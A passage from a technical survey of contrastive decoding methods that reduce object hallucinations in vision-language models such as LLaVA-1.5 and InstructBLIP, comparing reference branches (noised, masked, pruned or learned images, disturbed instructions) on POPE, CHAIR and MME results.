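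Removing parts of M3ID also gave mixed results, and neither the growing strength nor the threshold was clearly more important. On short captions, the 7B model had a CHAIR-S of 16.7% without the growing strength, 14.1% without the threshold and 13.6% with both. The 13B model had 14.4%, 14.8% and 13.0%, respectively.

Correcting too strongly causes what Favero and colleagues call overcompensation. Raising λ to 0.1 increased CHAIR-S for the 7B model from 13.6% to 16.3% and cut Cover from 55.0% to 45.5%. In one example, the caption described a dog on a leash but left out the man holding the leash, who would have been easy to predict from the text alone.

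On POPE, M3ID raised average accuracy from 64.9% to 70.3% for the 7B model and from 63.8% to 77.5% for the 13B model. The 13B model's share of "Yes" answers fell from 83.7% to 61.8%. Together, these figures imply that the share of absent objects it wrongly affirmed fell from 70% to 34%, while the share of present objects it recognised fell from 98% to 89%. The original model answered "Yes" so often that almost any shift towards "No" would have raised its accuracy.

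The answer to a POPE question is a single word, so α would normally still be close to zero. Favero and colleagues therefore also counted about ten tokens of the question, which gives an α of about 0.22. They presumably also used a threshold higher than 0.3, since either "Yes" or "No" usually has a probability above 0.5.

They also used M3ID to create training data. They fine-tuned LLaVA to prefer M3ID's captions over captions whose first sentence came from M3ID and the rest from the model without the image. This lowered CHAIR-S on short captions slightly further, to 13.5% and 12.6%, and raised POPE accuracy to 74.4% and 79.2%, but it requires training, which M3ID alone does not.

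Favero and colleagues conclude that object hallucinations come from excessive reliance on the language prior rather than poor visual understanding. Their results support a weaker claim, because M3ID left about 70% to 90% of the baseline's hallucinated captions, measured by CHAIR-S. Some hallucinations may come from the language prior and others from misreading the image.

Anand and colleagues also point out that late in a caption, the predictions with and without the image are almost the same, so contrasting them adds little information however large α is. They tried removing both the image and the text tokens with the most attention from the reference. The distance between the two predictions then stopped falling, but CHAIR-S improved by only 2.2 points on LLaVA-1.5 and by less than one point on two newer models.

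### Correcting the answers a model gives without an image

Zhang and colleagues asked models about the colour, shape and number of everyday objects without showing them a picture. The models tended to give particular answers anyway, such as "white", "round" and "many". To correct this bias on questions with a fixed set of answers, Zhang and colleagues calibrate the predictions by dividing each answer's probability with the image by its probability without the image, then applying softmax to the results. With no image, every ratio is one, so all the answers become equally likely.

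An invented yes-or-no question shows how calibration differs from subtraction.

| Answer | With image | Without image | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 70% | 80% | 0.875 |
| No | 30% | 20% | 1.5 |

The calibrated answer is "No", because the image lowered the model's probability of "Yes" from 0.8 to 0.7. Subtraction with α = 1 would still give "Yes", since 0.7² ÷ 0.8 = 0.61 is larger than 0.3² ÷ 0.2 = 0.45. Calibration gives the predictions with and without the image equal weight, so it ranks the answers as subtraction would with an extremely large α.

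Calibration assumes that without an image every answer should be equally likely. This assumption suits POPE, where half the correct answers are "Yes", but suits other questions less well. In some subjects in MMMU, a collection of college exam questions with images, removing the image left accuracy unchanged or improved it. In such cases the text contains useful evidence, and correcting for it can make answers worse.

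The assumption also fails for open-ended answers, because "butter" should remain likely after "peanut" even without a picture. For these answers, Zhang and colleagues use the formula and cutoff of Leng and colleagues, with the usual α = 1 and β = 0.1, and change only the reference. They either remove the image tokens or replace them with a placeholder for an unknown token.

On MME's four hallucination subtasks, LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 573 out of 800 with ordinary sampling, 587 with a noised-image reference and 613 with the image tokens removed from the reference. The 13B model scored 572, 570 and 623. Scores on these subtasks vary widely between runs, so the 26-point difference between the two references on the smaller model could easily be chance, and the 53-point difference on the larger model is only suggestive.

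Zhang and colleagues also showed that default sampling is a weak baseline. On the COCO version of POPE, LLaVA-1.5-7B averaged 81.4% accuracy with default sampling and 84.7% with noised-image subtraction. Better sampling settings without subtraction gave 85.5%. Adding their debiasing raised the reported accuracy to 87.5%, although the precision and recall they list imply about 86.6%. Most of the total gain therefore came from the better sampling settings.

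### Correcting more when the language prior is confident

Suppose a caption begins "An image of a man walking his", and the picture shows a bear. A language model without the picture would strongly expect "dog". Manevich and Tsarfaty (2024), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models (LVLMs) via Language-Contrastive Decoding (LCD)*, propose correcting most strongly in cases like this, when the image-free prediction is confident. They set

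α = 3 / H(pᵣ),

where H(pᵣ) is the entropy of the image-free prediction, a measure of its uncertainty (here H is not the Hellinger distance). With natural logarithms, 20 equally likely words have an entropy of 3.0 and give α = 1. Two equally likely words give α = 4.3. If one word has 99% and another 1%, α rises to about 54.

Such large values would be dangerous without the plausibility cutoff, which Manevich and Tsarfaty keep at 0.1. When the model is almost certain of a token with or without the image, as with the end of "unicorn", the cutoff rules out every other token. The correction can change the output only when the image makes another token plausible, as with the bear.

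Manevich and Tsarfaty compared the method with sampling on four models. On detailed descriptions, CHAIR-S fell from 67.2% to 61.0% for LLaVA-1.5 and from 27.4% to 17.4% for a Vicuna-based version of InstructBLIP. On POPE, F1 rose in 11 of 12 comparisons, by up to 3.6 points for InstructBLIP but by less than half a point for LLaVA-1.5. They suggest that InstructBLIP benefits more because its developers left the language model unchanged during training on images, which may have preserved a stronger language prior.

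A large α also sharpens the distribution, so some of the improvement over sampling may be unrelated to the missing image. Manevich and Tsarfaty acknowledge that their method targets only hallucinations caused by language, not those caused by poor visual understanding.

### Replacing the image with a caption

*CODE* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2024) replaces the image tokens in the reference branch with the model's own detailed description of the picture. The model writes this description before answering the user's question. The description usually omits some details and may include hallucinated objects. Subtracting the reference prediction is meant to favour what the real image adds.

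CODE adjusts both the contrast strength α and the cutoff β at every step. It calculates a divergence D between the two predictions, which ranges from 0 when they are identical to 1 when they are completely different, and sets α = 1 − D and β = D. CODE therefore uses a strong contrast and keeps many candidate tokens when the predictions agree, but relies more on the prediction made from the image when they disagree, using a weak contrast and a strict cutoff.

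This limits how much the contrast can change the choice of word. If the model gives two words probabilities of 80% and 20% using the image, but 20% and 80% using the description, D is about 0.89. The cutoff then removes the word that was less likely given the image, and CODE makes the same choice as greedy decoding. The contrast mainly matters when the top words in the original prediction have nearly equal probabilities.

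The formula can also work against a correct description. If the description mentions a dog that is in the picture but doesn't mention a surfboard, the reference branch will favour "dog". Subtracting that branch's prediction then raises the relative score of "surfboard", which the model may be about to hallucinate.

The successor to CODE, presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, drops the subtraction. Chen, Zhang and colleagues, in *VCGD*, trained a separate model, based on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, to write short factual clues about the image that are relevant to the question. Their formula combines the two sets of logits as

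(1 − α) · ℓₒ(w) + α · ℓ꜀(w),

where ℓ꜀ comes from the branch with the clues. This is a weighted average, so words that the clues support become more likely. The weight α depends on how well an image-text matching model judges the clues to fit the picture.

Their tests, which used the adversarial setting of POPE, also give results for CODE.

| Model | Greedy | Noised image | CODE | VCGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
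| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 84.0% | 81.0% | 84.2% | 85.0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-34B | 86.5% | 85.2% | 86.9% | 87.8% |
| InternVL-26B | 85.8% | 81.7% | 86.9% | 88.2% |

CODE improves on greedy decoding by only 0.2 to 1.1 points. VCGD gains more, but it adds information from a second model that has also processed the image, so its results are weak evidence about contrastive decoding. Its results also depend on the quality of that second model, and InternVL's accuracy fell to 81.7% when the second model was an untrained captioner with 3 billion parameters.

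### What a missing image and a noisy one each remove

*Delve into Visual Contrastive Decoding for Hallucination Mitigation of Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) describes removing the image as a way to induce hallucinations from language priors. Subtracting the resulting prediction removes what the text alone suggests and amplifies everything the image contributes, including misreadings such as the towel mistaken for a surfboard.

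A noised image can retain some visual information, such as rough shapes or the general scene. Suppose a model is captioning a photo of a beach with no surfboard, and the caption so far reads "The image shows a". If mild noise leaves the beach recognisable, the reference may predict "surfboard", and the subtraction can cancel that association. A reference with no image has no information about the beach, so it gives "surfboard" a low score and the subtraction does little to suppress the word. Once the caption mentions a beach, the image-free reference can also predict "surfboard", and the subtraction can then suppress it.

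Anand and colleagues found that M3ID still produced many objects that often appear with dining tables, such as cups and bottles, which fits this explanation. But Zhang and colleagues found that results varied more, and depended more on the type of question, when the reference used noise or a blank image than when it used no image.

Anand and colleagues also compared M3ID with noised-image subtraction on detailed captions. Recall here means the same as Cover.

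| Model | CHAIR-S, sampling | CHAIR-S, noised image | CHAIR-S, M3ID | Recall, noised image | Recall, M3ID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 57.0 | 53.3 | 47.1 | 77.9 | 74.8 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 37.4 | 36.4 | 36.1 | 68.6 | 68.7 |
| Qwen2-VL | 33.2 | 29.0 | 28.8 | 67.3 | 64.8 |

M3ID has a clear advantage over the noised-image method only on LLaVA-1.5, the oldest of the three models, and there it also mentions fewer of the objects that are present. On POPE, the two methods were within 0.3 percentage points of each other on all three models. M3ID also increases the contrast strength as it generates text, which the noised-image method does not do, so its advantage on LLaVA-1.5 may not come from removing the image.

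## Which distorted view makes the best reference?

Noise spread evenly over a photograph can reduce support for both present and absent objects. In the beach example, it hides the dog but also the sand and sea that led the model to expect a surfboard, so the logits for both "dog" and "surfboard" may fall. Later methods therefore remove visual information from the reference branch more selectively.

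*Self-Introspective Decoding* (Huo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) argues that noise can harm correct answers. In its example, the correct next word for a picture is "baseball", and adding noise makes "football" and "basketball" more likely and "baseball" much less likely. But the formula should favor "baseball" in this case, because a low reference logit gives the word a large positive adjustment.

Their measurements are better evidence. They tested LLaVA-1.5-7B on the COCO version of POPE, with and without the plausibility cutoff.

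| Decoding | Accuracy, random | Accuracy, adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 88.8% | 79.3% |
| Greedy, noised image subtracted | 87.8% | 80.9% |
| Sampling | 84.9% | 78.7% |
| Sampling, noised image subtracted | 87.7% | 80.9% |
| Same, without the cutoff | 83.3% | 76.2% |

With greedy decoding, the subtraction lowered the score by a point on the easy questions and raised it by 1.6 points on the hard ones. With sampling, it seemed to help on both, but without the cutoff it did worse than plain sampling. Some of that loss may come from implausible tokens like "kite" rather than from confusing "Yes" with "No". Huo and colleagues also found that the model still answered most yes-or-no questions correctly when it saw only the noised image. In those cases, the two branches largely agree, so the subtraction has little effect.

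### Noise, blur, removal and editing

*Delve into Visual Contrastive Decoding for Hallucination Mitigation of Large Vision-Language Models*, by Lee, Tsai and Chiu, compares four references on InstructBLIP, LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen-VL. The first two are the familiar noised image and missing image. The third is the original image shrunk by a factor of 32 on each side and enlarged again, which leaves only coarse patches of colour. The fourth is the original image with whatever the question asked about inserted by an image-editing model, InstructPix2Pix. For the question "Is there a car in the image?", the editing instruction was "a car".

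The tests were the three POPE settings and all 14 subtasks of MME. The table gives the average accuracy over these four tests.

| Reference | InstructBLIP | LLaVA-1.5 | Qwen-VL | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.0% | 78.6% | 81.0% | 78.5% |
| Noised image | 79.1% | 81.1% | 82.7% | 81.0% |
| No image | 81.5% | 82.2% | 82.7% | 82.1% |
| Downsampled image | 80.7% | 82.8% | 83.8% | 82.4% |
| Edited image | 81.9% | 80.4% | 81.8% | 81.4% |

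(The published baseline for InstructBLIP in the popular setting is 73.3%, but the overall average only works out if it is 77.3%, which the table assumes.)

No reference was best in every test. Editing was best on three of the four tests with InstructBLIP, but it made Qwen-VL slightly worse than no subtraction in the random and popular settings. Downsampling had the best overall average and beat noise in all twelve combinations of model and test. The baseline without subtraction probably used sampling, since LLaVA-1.5 scored 83.2% with it in the random setting, closer to the 84.9% that Huo and colleagues measured with sampling than to their 88.8% with greedy decoding.

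Unlike the other three, editing adds the object in question to the image. If the question is about a car and the photograph has none, the edit adds one and the reference prediction becomes a confident "Yes", so the subtraction pushes the answer toward "No". If there is already a car, the edit changes little, and the subtraction has little effect. However, the method has to know which object to add, so it is hard to use for open-ended descriptions.

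Lee, Tsai and Chiu also counted how many answers each reference corrected and how many it spoiled. Every reference did some of both, and its gain in accuracy is the difference. On InstructBLIP and LLaVA-1.5, different references mostly corrected different answers, so the researchers subtracted all four together, giving more weight to references whose predictions were more uncertain (had higher entropy). This raised the overall average to 83.3%, only 0.9 points above downsampling alone, and requires five predictions per token instead of two.

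### Masking the most prominent objects

A good reference for the beach photograph would lose the dog and keep the beach. Chen, Liu and Qiu (2026), in *Mask What Matters*, try to produce one with DINO, an image model that learns from unlabelled pictures and whose attention tends to fall on objects. Their procedure is:

1. Run DINO once on the photograph and average the attention maps from its last layer.
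2. Mark the 80% of the image area that receives the most attention.
3. Fill the marked area with the photograph's average colour.
4. Use the result as the reference image, with the usual formula and cutoff.

On POPE, averaged over its three datasets, this raised the accuracy of LLaVA-1.5-7B from 84.7% to 89.5% in the random setting and from 80.8% to 85.7% in the popular setting. With a noised reference, accuracy reached 87.6% and 83.0%, respectively. Qwen-VL gained less, for example from 86.1% to 88.0% in the random setting. Chen and colleagues call their baseline "regular" decoding, which appears to be sampling, judging by its scores. With greedy decoding and no subtraction, Huo and colleagues measured 88.8% for LLaVA-1.5 in the random setting, although they used the original COCO labels and Chen and colleagues used the corrected ones.

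Masking 80% of an image removes far more than a single object such as a dog, but masking only the most prominent 20% worked almost as well. F1 on the COCO questions varied by at most 0.6 points between those sizes. The most prominent 20% may contain nearly everything that matters, or the exact choice of region may matter little. Testing a random mask of the same size would help to separate these explanations, but the published comparisons vary only the mask's area and filling.

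The mask also doesn't depend on the user's question. If someone asks about a small cup in the background, DINO may leave it visible while hiding the people in front. The cup would then be visible in both branches' images, so the subtraction would do little to strengthen the prediction that it is there.

### Keeping the least attended image tokens

Huo and colleagues' method, SID, uses the vision-language model's own attention to select what goes into the reference, and repeats the selection for every token the model generates. They argue that an ideal reference makes the correct word unlikely but keeps objects that often appear alongside it likely.

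SID's reference branch begins with the complete image. After the third layer of the language model (the fifth in InstructBLIP), SID ranks the image tokens by how much attention they receive from the latest text token. It keeps the 10% that receive the least and drops the others for the remaining layers. InstructBLIP gives its language model only 32 image tokens, so about three remain.

When the question is about a cup in the foreground, the image tokens left after pruning mostly show the background. Using only these least attended tokens reduced accuracy on yes-or-no questions to about 50%, so they contain little information about the object in question. But the early layers have already processed the whole picture, so the reference retains some information about the scene. Removing every image token after the first layer worked less well. Pruning late in the network made the reference too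 similar to ordinary decoding, because the model had already absorbed the image by then.

The baseline makes a large difference to the reported gains. These are the results for LLaVA-1.5-7B, with POPE averaged over three datasets and CHAIR-S measured on 500 detailed captions:

| Measure | Greedy | Greedy with SID | Sampling | Sampling with SID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPE accuracy, random | 88.8% | 89.5% | 84.8% | 88.9% |
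| POPE accuracy, popular | 82.8% | 85.1% | 80.0% | 84.0% |
| CHAIR-S | 49.6% | 44.2% | 51.3% | 45.0% |

In the random setting, SID gains 4.1 points over sampling but only 0.7 over greedy decoding. Captions improve by about the same amount with either decoding method. On InstructBLIP with greedy decoding, SID lowered CHAIR-S from 54.6% to 42.3%, though a noised reference already lowered it to 44.0%.

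SID also depends less on the cutoff than a noised reference does. Without the cutoff, SID with sampling scored 87.2% on the random COCO questions and 82.2% on the adversarial ones, well above plain sampling. A noised reference scored below plain sampling in the same test. This is fairly direct evidence that SID's adjustments are more useful than those from noise, at least on this model.

### Keeping the most attended image tokens

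Woo, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Miss the Forest for the Trees*, propose almost the opposite. They noticed that models concentrate their attention on a few image tokens, which they call "blind tokens", even when every pixel is identical or the picture is unrelated to the question. Setting the blind tokens to zero hardly changed the models' answers, while setting all the others to zero often left "Yes" and "No" about equally likely. The useful details therefore seemed to be in the tokens that received less attention.

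Their method, AvisC, builds its reference in three steps at every token:

1. Rank the layers by how much attention they give to the image, and select the top layers that together account for half of it.
2. Average each image token's attention over those layers. A token is blind if its average is more than one standard deviation above the mean.
3. Set all the other image tokens to zero and run the model on what remains.

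AvisC then applies the usual subtraction formula, with α = 3 for InstructBLIP and 2.5 for LLaVA-1.5. On the COCO version of POPE, it raised InstructBLIP's accuracy from 82.3% with ordinary sampling to 88.7% in the random setting, and from 73.1% to 81.6% in the adversarial setting. LLaVA-1.5 improved from 84.5% to 87.9% in the random setting but hardly at all in the adversarial one. On MME's hallucination subtasks, InstructBLIP gained 32 points and LLaVA-1.5 gained 19, both about the size of the standard deviation between runs.

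AvisC's large α complicates these comparisons. With an uninformative reference, α = 3 is equivalent to a sampling temperature of 0.25, while the noised-image method's default of α = 1 is equivalent to 0.5. AvisC would therefore be closer to greedy decoding than the other methods even if blind tokens had no special role.

SID and AvisC keep opposite ends of the attention ranking, and both may help because attention means different things in different layers. Anand and colleagues, who adopt SID's selection, note that attention in the first layers is a better guide to a token's importance, because some tokens later attract attention regardless of their content. SID's least attended tokens and AvisC's most attended ones could then both be uninformative. This explanation fits InstructBLIP, which attends to the image most in its later layers, better than LLaVA-1.5, which does so in its earlier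 ones. It may also be that many different references help, as long as they contain little information about the object.

### Aiming at the evidence for each question

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrast Where It Matters*, first tested which parts of a picture LLaVA-1.5-7B relied on in the adversarial setting of POPE. For objects that were present, they masked either the object or another area of equal size and measured how much this reduced the "Yes" logit relative to the "No" logit. Masking the object caused a reduction 3.32 logits larger than masking the other area when the model had originally answered correctly, but only 0.57 logits larger when it had answered wrongly.

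The model wrongly answered "Yes" to 453 of the 1,500 questions about absent objects. For 136 of these errors, they masked the object that had received the most attention in the middle layers. This corrected 23.5% of the errors, while masking an equal area elsewhere corrected 2.2%. Some hallucinations therefore come from the image itself, as when the model mistakes a towel for a surfboard.

Visual Evidence-Guided Decoding (VEGD) looks for the image region relevant to each question. It runs the model once and examines its attention heads, parallel units that compute separate attention weights. From layers 10 to 20, it selects six heads that attend strongly to the image and whose attention forms compact patches. When the maps from these heads were averaged, the highest point fell inside the object in question 63.2% of the time, compared with 27.8% when all heads were averaged. To make the reference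 image, VEGD takes the region where scores are above average and fills it with a neutral colour. It also increases both branches' attention to that region while generating the answer.

However, masking the motorcycle makes "Yes" less likely in the reference, so subtraction would reinforce the mistake. VEGD partly avoids this by subtracting only when the two predictions differ substantially. It measures their distance D as half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, and sets

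s(w) = ℓₒ(w) + 3ℓᵣ(w) if D < 0.5,

s(w) = 2ℓₒ(w) − ℓᵣ(w) if D ≥ 0.5.

Suppose the probability of "Yes" is 60% with the motorcycle visible and 30% with it masked. Subtraction would raise "Yes" to 84%. But D is only 0.3, so VEGD adds the predictions instead, and "Yes" falls to 11%. If masking had reduced "Yes" from 90% to 20%, D would be 0.7, and VEGD would subtract, reinforcing the mistake. The extra attention to the region might still help the model recognise the object as a motorcycle.

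Li and colleagues compared VEGD with sampling at a temperature of 1. On the COCO questions, averaged over the three POPE settings, accuracy rose from 80.6% to 85.9% for LLaVA-1.5-7B and from 77.9% to 85.0% for InstructBLIP. In captions of up to 128 tokens, CHAIR-S fell from 53.0% to 48.4% for LLaVA-1.5. It also fell for all five newer models they tested, but the size of the drop varied widely. It fell from 31.2% to 26.2% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, but only from 31.8% to 31.2% for InternVL3-9B.

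The masked reference accounts for most of the gain on adversarial questions. It raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy from 75.9% to 80.4%, and the extra attention added about one more point. But some of the improvement may not depend on where the mask falls. VEGD uses a strict cutoff of β = 0.4, which on a yes-or-no question removes the less likely answer whenever the other has a probability above 71%. This makes sampling much less random, whatever the reference contains. When the two predictions are identical, adding them also quadruples the logits, which reduces the randomness further.

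### Learning the reference from hallucinated answers

Noise and masks are guesses about what will make a model hallucinate. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Contrastive Decoding*, instead train the reference on examples of hallucinations. They use preference datasets, which pair a good answer to a question about an image with a bad one, and train two copies of the component that converts image features into image tokens. One copy learns to make the good answers likely and the other the bad answers. For the second copy, g, the training loss is

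L = −log p(bad answer | question, g(image)),

averaged over the dataset. The rest of the model stays fixed. At each step, the method subtracts the prediction that uses the second copy from the one that uses the first, with the same formula as for noise.

Training only the second copy worked about as well as training both. Trained on the BPO dataset and tested with greedy decoding on LLaVA-1.5-7B, this version raised POPE accuracy from 86.7% to 87.8% in the random setting and from 84.7% to 86.3% in the popular setting. Chen and colleagues present the method mainly as a way to reduce hallucinations without weakening general abilities. On SEED-Bench, a general test of image understanding, it left the score unchanged at 58.6%, while a noised reference lowered it to 57.0%.

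They also compared the learned reference with two simpler ones. MM-Vet tests open-ended answers, and HallusionBench includes pictures that contradict expectations. The POPE figures match their results for the popular setting.

| Reference | POPE accuracy | MM-Vet | HallusionBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7% | 23.7 | 39.2 |
| Noised image | 85.7% | 24.4 | 39.0 |
| A different, randomly chosen image | 86.1% | 25.1 | 37.0 |
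| Learned | 86.3% | 29.4 | 40.2 |

On POPE, a random photograph did almost as well as the learned reference, even though it contains no information about which objects the model tends to invent in the original picture. The learned reference had a clearer advantage on MM-Vet, but the gain depended on the training data. It was 5.7 points with BPO and between 1.4 and 2.4 points with the three other datasets.

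### Subtracting two references together

If hallucinations have several causes, a single reference may miss some of them. Anand and colleagues therefore combine two in CRoPS. One keeps the complete text but only the least attended image tokens, as in SID. The other has no image and keeps only the least attended text tokens. With p₁ and p₂ as their predictions, the score for each token is

s(w) = (1 + α₁ + α₂) · log pₒ(w) − α₁ · log p₁(w) − α₂ · log p₂(w).

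The weight α₁ is always 1, while α₂ grows with the length of the text as in M3ID, with λ = 0.02. The image-based reference therefore dominates at first and the text-based one later. After 100 tokens, the text-based reference receives only about 13 text tokens, so its continuation might make little sense. CRoPS keeps the plausibility cutoff and a confidence threshold like M3ID's.

The baseline for these detailed captions was top-p sampling with p = 0.9. Recall again means the share of annotated objects mentioned.

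| Model | CHAIR-S, sampling | CHAIR-S, SID | CHAIR-S, CRoPS | Recall, sampling | Recall, CRoPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 57.0 | 48.9 | 39.5 | 75.0 | 76.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 50.2 | 47.0 | 38.5 | 76.4 | 75.1 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 37.4 | 37.0 | 33.2 | 66.3 | 66.2 |
| Qwen2-VL | 33.2 | 30.6 | 26.9 | 68.1 | 67.4 |

CRoPS achieves these large reductions without leaving out many more objects. On POPE, it gained about two points over sampling on each of the three models tested, averaged over the three settings. Part of the improvement in captions may come from less random decoding. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, beam search, which keeps the five most likely partial texts instead of sampling, lowered CHAIR-S to 50.7% without any reference.

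The choice of references also matters. Combining SID's reference with M3ID's, which keeps all the text, gave a CHAIR-S of 45.1%, compared with 39.5% for CRoPS. In another test, Anand and colleagues used only the text-based reference. CHAIR-S was 43.2% when it kept the least attended text tokens but 50.7% when it kept the same number chosen at random, so the selection itself contributes to the gain.

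### What makes a good reference?

Most of these methods have results for LLaVA-1.5-7B in the adversarial setting of POPE, but the baselines differ too much for a fair ranking. The masking figures are averages over three datasets, while the SID, AvisC and VEGD figures cover only COCO.

| Reference | Baseline decoding | Accuracy without | Accuracy with | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downsampled image | probably sampling | 78.8% | 81.1% | 2.3 |
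| Prominent objects masked | probably sampling | 77.4% | 81.9% | 4.5 |
| SID | greedy | 79.3% | 83.3% | 4.0 |
| SID | sampling | 78.7% | 82.6% | 3.9 |
| AvisC | sampling | 77.1% | 77.5% | 0.4 |
| VEGD | sampling | 75.9% | 81.4% | 5.5 |
| Learned, both copies trained | greedy | 83.5% | 83.7% | 0.2 |

The baselines range from 75.9% to 83.5%, a difference larger than any of the gains. The highest baseline, from the tests of the learned reference, is higher than the final score of every other method in the table.

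Comparisons within a single study are more informative. Downsampling consistently beat noise, and SID still helped without the cutoff, but noise did not. Both results suggest that a reference should lose the details that identify an object but keep some of the surrounding scene. However, a random photograph also did better than noise on POPE, even though it keeps nothing of the original scene, so this explanation is tentative.

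The right distortion also depends on the cause of the error, which isn't known in advance. The reference should keep the sea if the sea made the model predict a surfboard, but it should keep the towel if the model misidentified the towel as a surfboard.

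## How do the instruction-based and image-biased variants work?

Two variants from early 2024 leave the image in the reference branch unchanged, instead of weakening it with noise, masks or pruned image tokens. Instruction contrastive decoding changes the instruction that accompanies the image and subtracts the resulting prediction. Image-biased decoding makes a second prediction with the model attending more strongly to the image, then moves the output towards that prediction instead of away from it.

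### Disturbing the instruction

*Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models with Instruction Contrastive Decoding* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced instruction contrastive decoding (ICD). Its reference branch receives the same image and request, plus a role prefix such as "You are a confused object detector". The prefix is meant to make the model less certain how the request relates to the image, so that it predicts familiar objects instead, which the subtraction can then suppress.

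The effect depends on where the prefix enters the model. InstructBLIP extracts image features with a small network called a Q-Former. This network receives both the image and the user's instruction, so it can extract different features for different questions. ICD puts the prefix into the Q-Former. PostMindLab's *ICD*, the code released with the paper, describes the resulting visual features as "vague and incomplete". Both branches use the same image, but the language model receives poorer image tokens in the reference branch, much as it would from a blurred photograph.

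LLaVA has no Q-Former, so the prefix can only go into the language model's prompt. Wang and colleagues compared the possible positions on POPE's random GQA questions. Putting the prefix only in the Q-Former worked best on InstructBLIP. Putting it only in the language model's prompt helped less on both InstructBLIP and LLaVA-1.5. Most of the benefit on InstructBLIP may therefore come from the poorer image features.

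### Do the prefixes cause hallucinations?

Wang and colleagues tried positive prefixes as well as negative ones. One positive prefix described the model as an object detector that recognises every different object, and a longer one added a focus on shapes, colours and relationships. A longer negative prefix asked for a fuzzy overview of the image.

They then counted hallucinations of the most frequent objects in COCO photographs, and of objects that commonly appear with a dining table. Both kinds of prefix increased these hallucinations, and the negative prefixes increased them more.

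Confusion doesn't easily explain the result for positive prefixes, which Wang and colleagues intended to make the model more confident. Any text unrelated to the question might make the Q-Former extract less relevant features, or an instruction to recognise every object might make the model name more objects. Like the noise experiment by Leng and colleagues, this experiment covers only common objects, so it doesn't rule out a general rise in errors.

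Huo and colleagues found that models usually refused to respond to the disturbed instruction in open-ended tasks. A refusal provides little information about which objects a model tends to invent. This may matter less after the first few words, because the reference branch then has to continue the original branch's caption. On yes-or-no questions, the disturbed instruction by itself reduced accuracy only slightly, so the two branches would often give the same answer.

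### A stronger subtraction than usual

The formula for ICD in the paper by Wang and colleagues is

s(w) = ℓₒ(w) − λ · ℓᵣ(w),

with λ = 1 and the usual plausibility cutoff of β = 0.1. The formula of Leng and colleagues is 2ℓₒ(w) − ℓᵣ(w) at its default strength, so it has an extra copy of the original logit. Without that copy, the score at λ = 1 is just the contrastive adjustment. The original prediction determines which tokens survive the cutoff but has no further influence on their ranking.

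Two invented cases show the difference. In both, the photograph contains a dog but no fork, and the cutoff keeps both words.

| Case | Next token | Original logit | Reference logit | Usual formula, 2ℓₒ − ℓᵣ | ICD formula, ℓₒ − ℓᵣ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model is right | dog | 5.0 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 0.5 |
| | fork | 3.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| Model hallucinates | dog | 3.0 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 0.3 |
| | fork | 4.0 | 4.2 | 3.8 | −0.2 |

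In the first case, the model gives "dog" a probability of 88%. The prefix happens to lower the logit for "fork" more than the one for "dog", so both formulas shift the balance towards "fork". The usual formula still gives "dog" 82%, but the ICD formula gives it only 38%. In the second case, the adjustment favours "dog", but only the ICD formula shifts the balance enough to put "dog" ahead of "fork". The stronger contrast therefore fixes more errors when the adjustment is right, but also causes more when it is wrong.

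For any λ below 1, the ICD formula ranks tokens in the same order as the usual formula with

α = λ / (1 − λ).

A λ of 0.5 corresponds to α = 1, and a λ of 0.9 to α = 9. As λ approaches 1, the equivalent α grows without limit.

The formula also gives poor results when the prefix has no effect. Every adjustment is then zero, so all tokens that pass the cutoff become equally likely. In the broccoli example, "carrot" would fall from 51% to 25%, and the combined probability of the three pieces of cutlery would rise from 49% to 75%. The usual formula would leave the original probabilities unchanged.

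The published results may not come from this stronger version, because Wang and colleagues say their settings follow earlier work, including the method of Leng and colleagues. Later researchers usually write ICD with the extra copy of the original logit. Examples are Huo and colleagues, Chen and colleagues, and *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (Bendre, Gupta and colleagues, 2026).

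### What ICD achieved

Wang and colleagues compared ICD with ordinary sampling and with noised-image subtraction. The POPE figures below are averages over the three datasets and three settings. The MME figures are totals out of 800 for the four hallucination subtasks.

| Measure | Model | Sampling | Noised image | ICD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPE accuracy | InstructBLIP | 76.3% | 80.1% | 81.2% |
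| POPE accuracy | MiniGPT-4 | 61.2% | 63.5% | 65.9% |
| MME | InstructBLIP | 338 | 367 | 427 |
| MME | MiniGPT-4 | 150 | 165 | 230 |
| CHAIR-S | InstructBLIP | 20.0% | 18.2% | 15.2% |

ICD did best in every row, but its advantage over noise on POPE was small for InstructBLIP. The two methods were 0.1 points apart on the adversarial questions from A-OKVQA and GQA.

On the same questions, using ICD instead of sampling raised the share of present objects that MiniGPT-4 recognised by about nine points. Its accuracy rose by only two to three points, so it must also have wrongly reported more absent objects as present.

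MiniGPT-4's baseline MME score of 150 is lower than the 200 a model would get by always answering "Yes" (50 on each subtask). Some of its improvement may come from following the answer format more reliably. InstructBLIP gained 88 points on MME, but less than 2 of them were on the existence subtask, which is the closest to object hallucination. The rest came from count, position and colour.

Wang and colleagues also combined ICD with image noise. They subtracted the noised-image predictions once with the plain instruction and once with the disturbed one, then contrasted the two results, which takes four predictions per token. On InstructBLIP, the combination scored higher than ICD alone on several MME subtasks, including colour, posters and landmarks, but lower on count and position.

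How often the adjustment favours objects that are present seems to depend heavily on the model. Chen and colleagues found that it did so on 93.6% of single-answer questions with LLaVA-1.5-7B but on only 42.4% with the 7-billion-parameter InstructBLIP.

### Making the model attend more to the image

*IBD* (Zhu, Ji and colleagues, 2024) introduces image-biased decoding with the example of a photograph showing a laptop, a monitor and a plant. When the caption so far ends "including a laptop, a monitor, and a", the model predicts "keyboard", which often follows "computer" in text but isn't in the picture. Image-biased decoding creates a branch that should make this error less often, rather than one that makes it more often.

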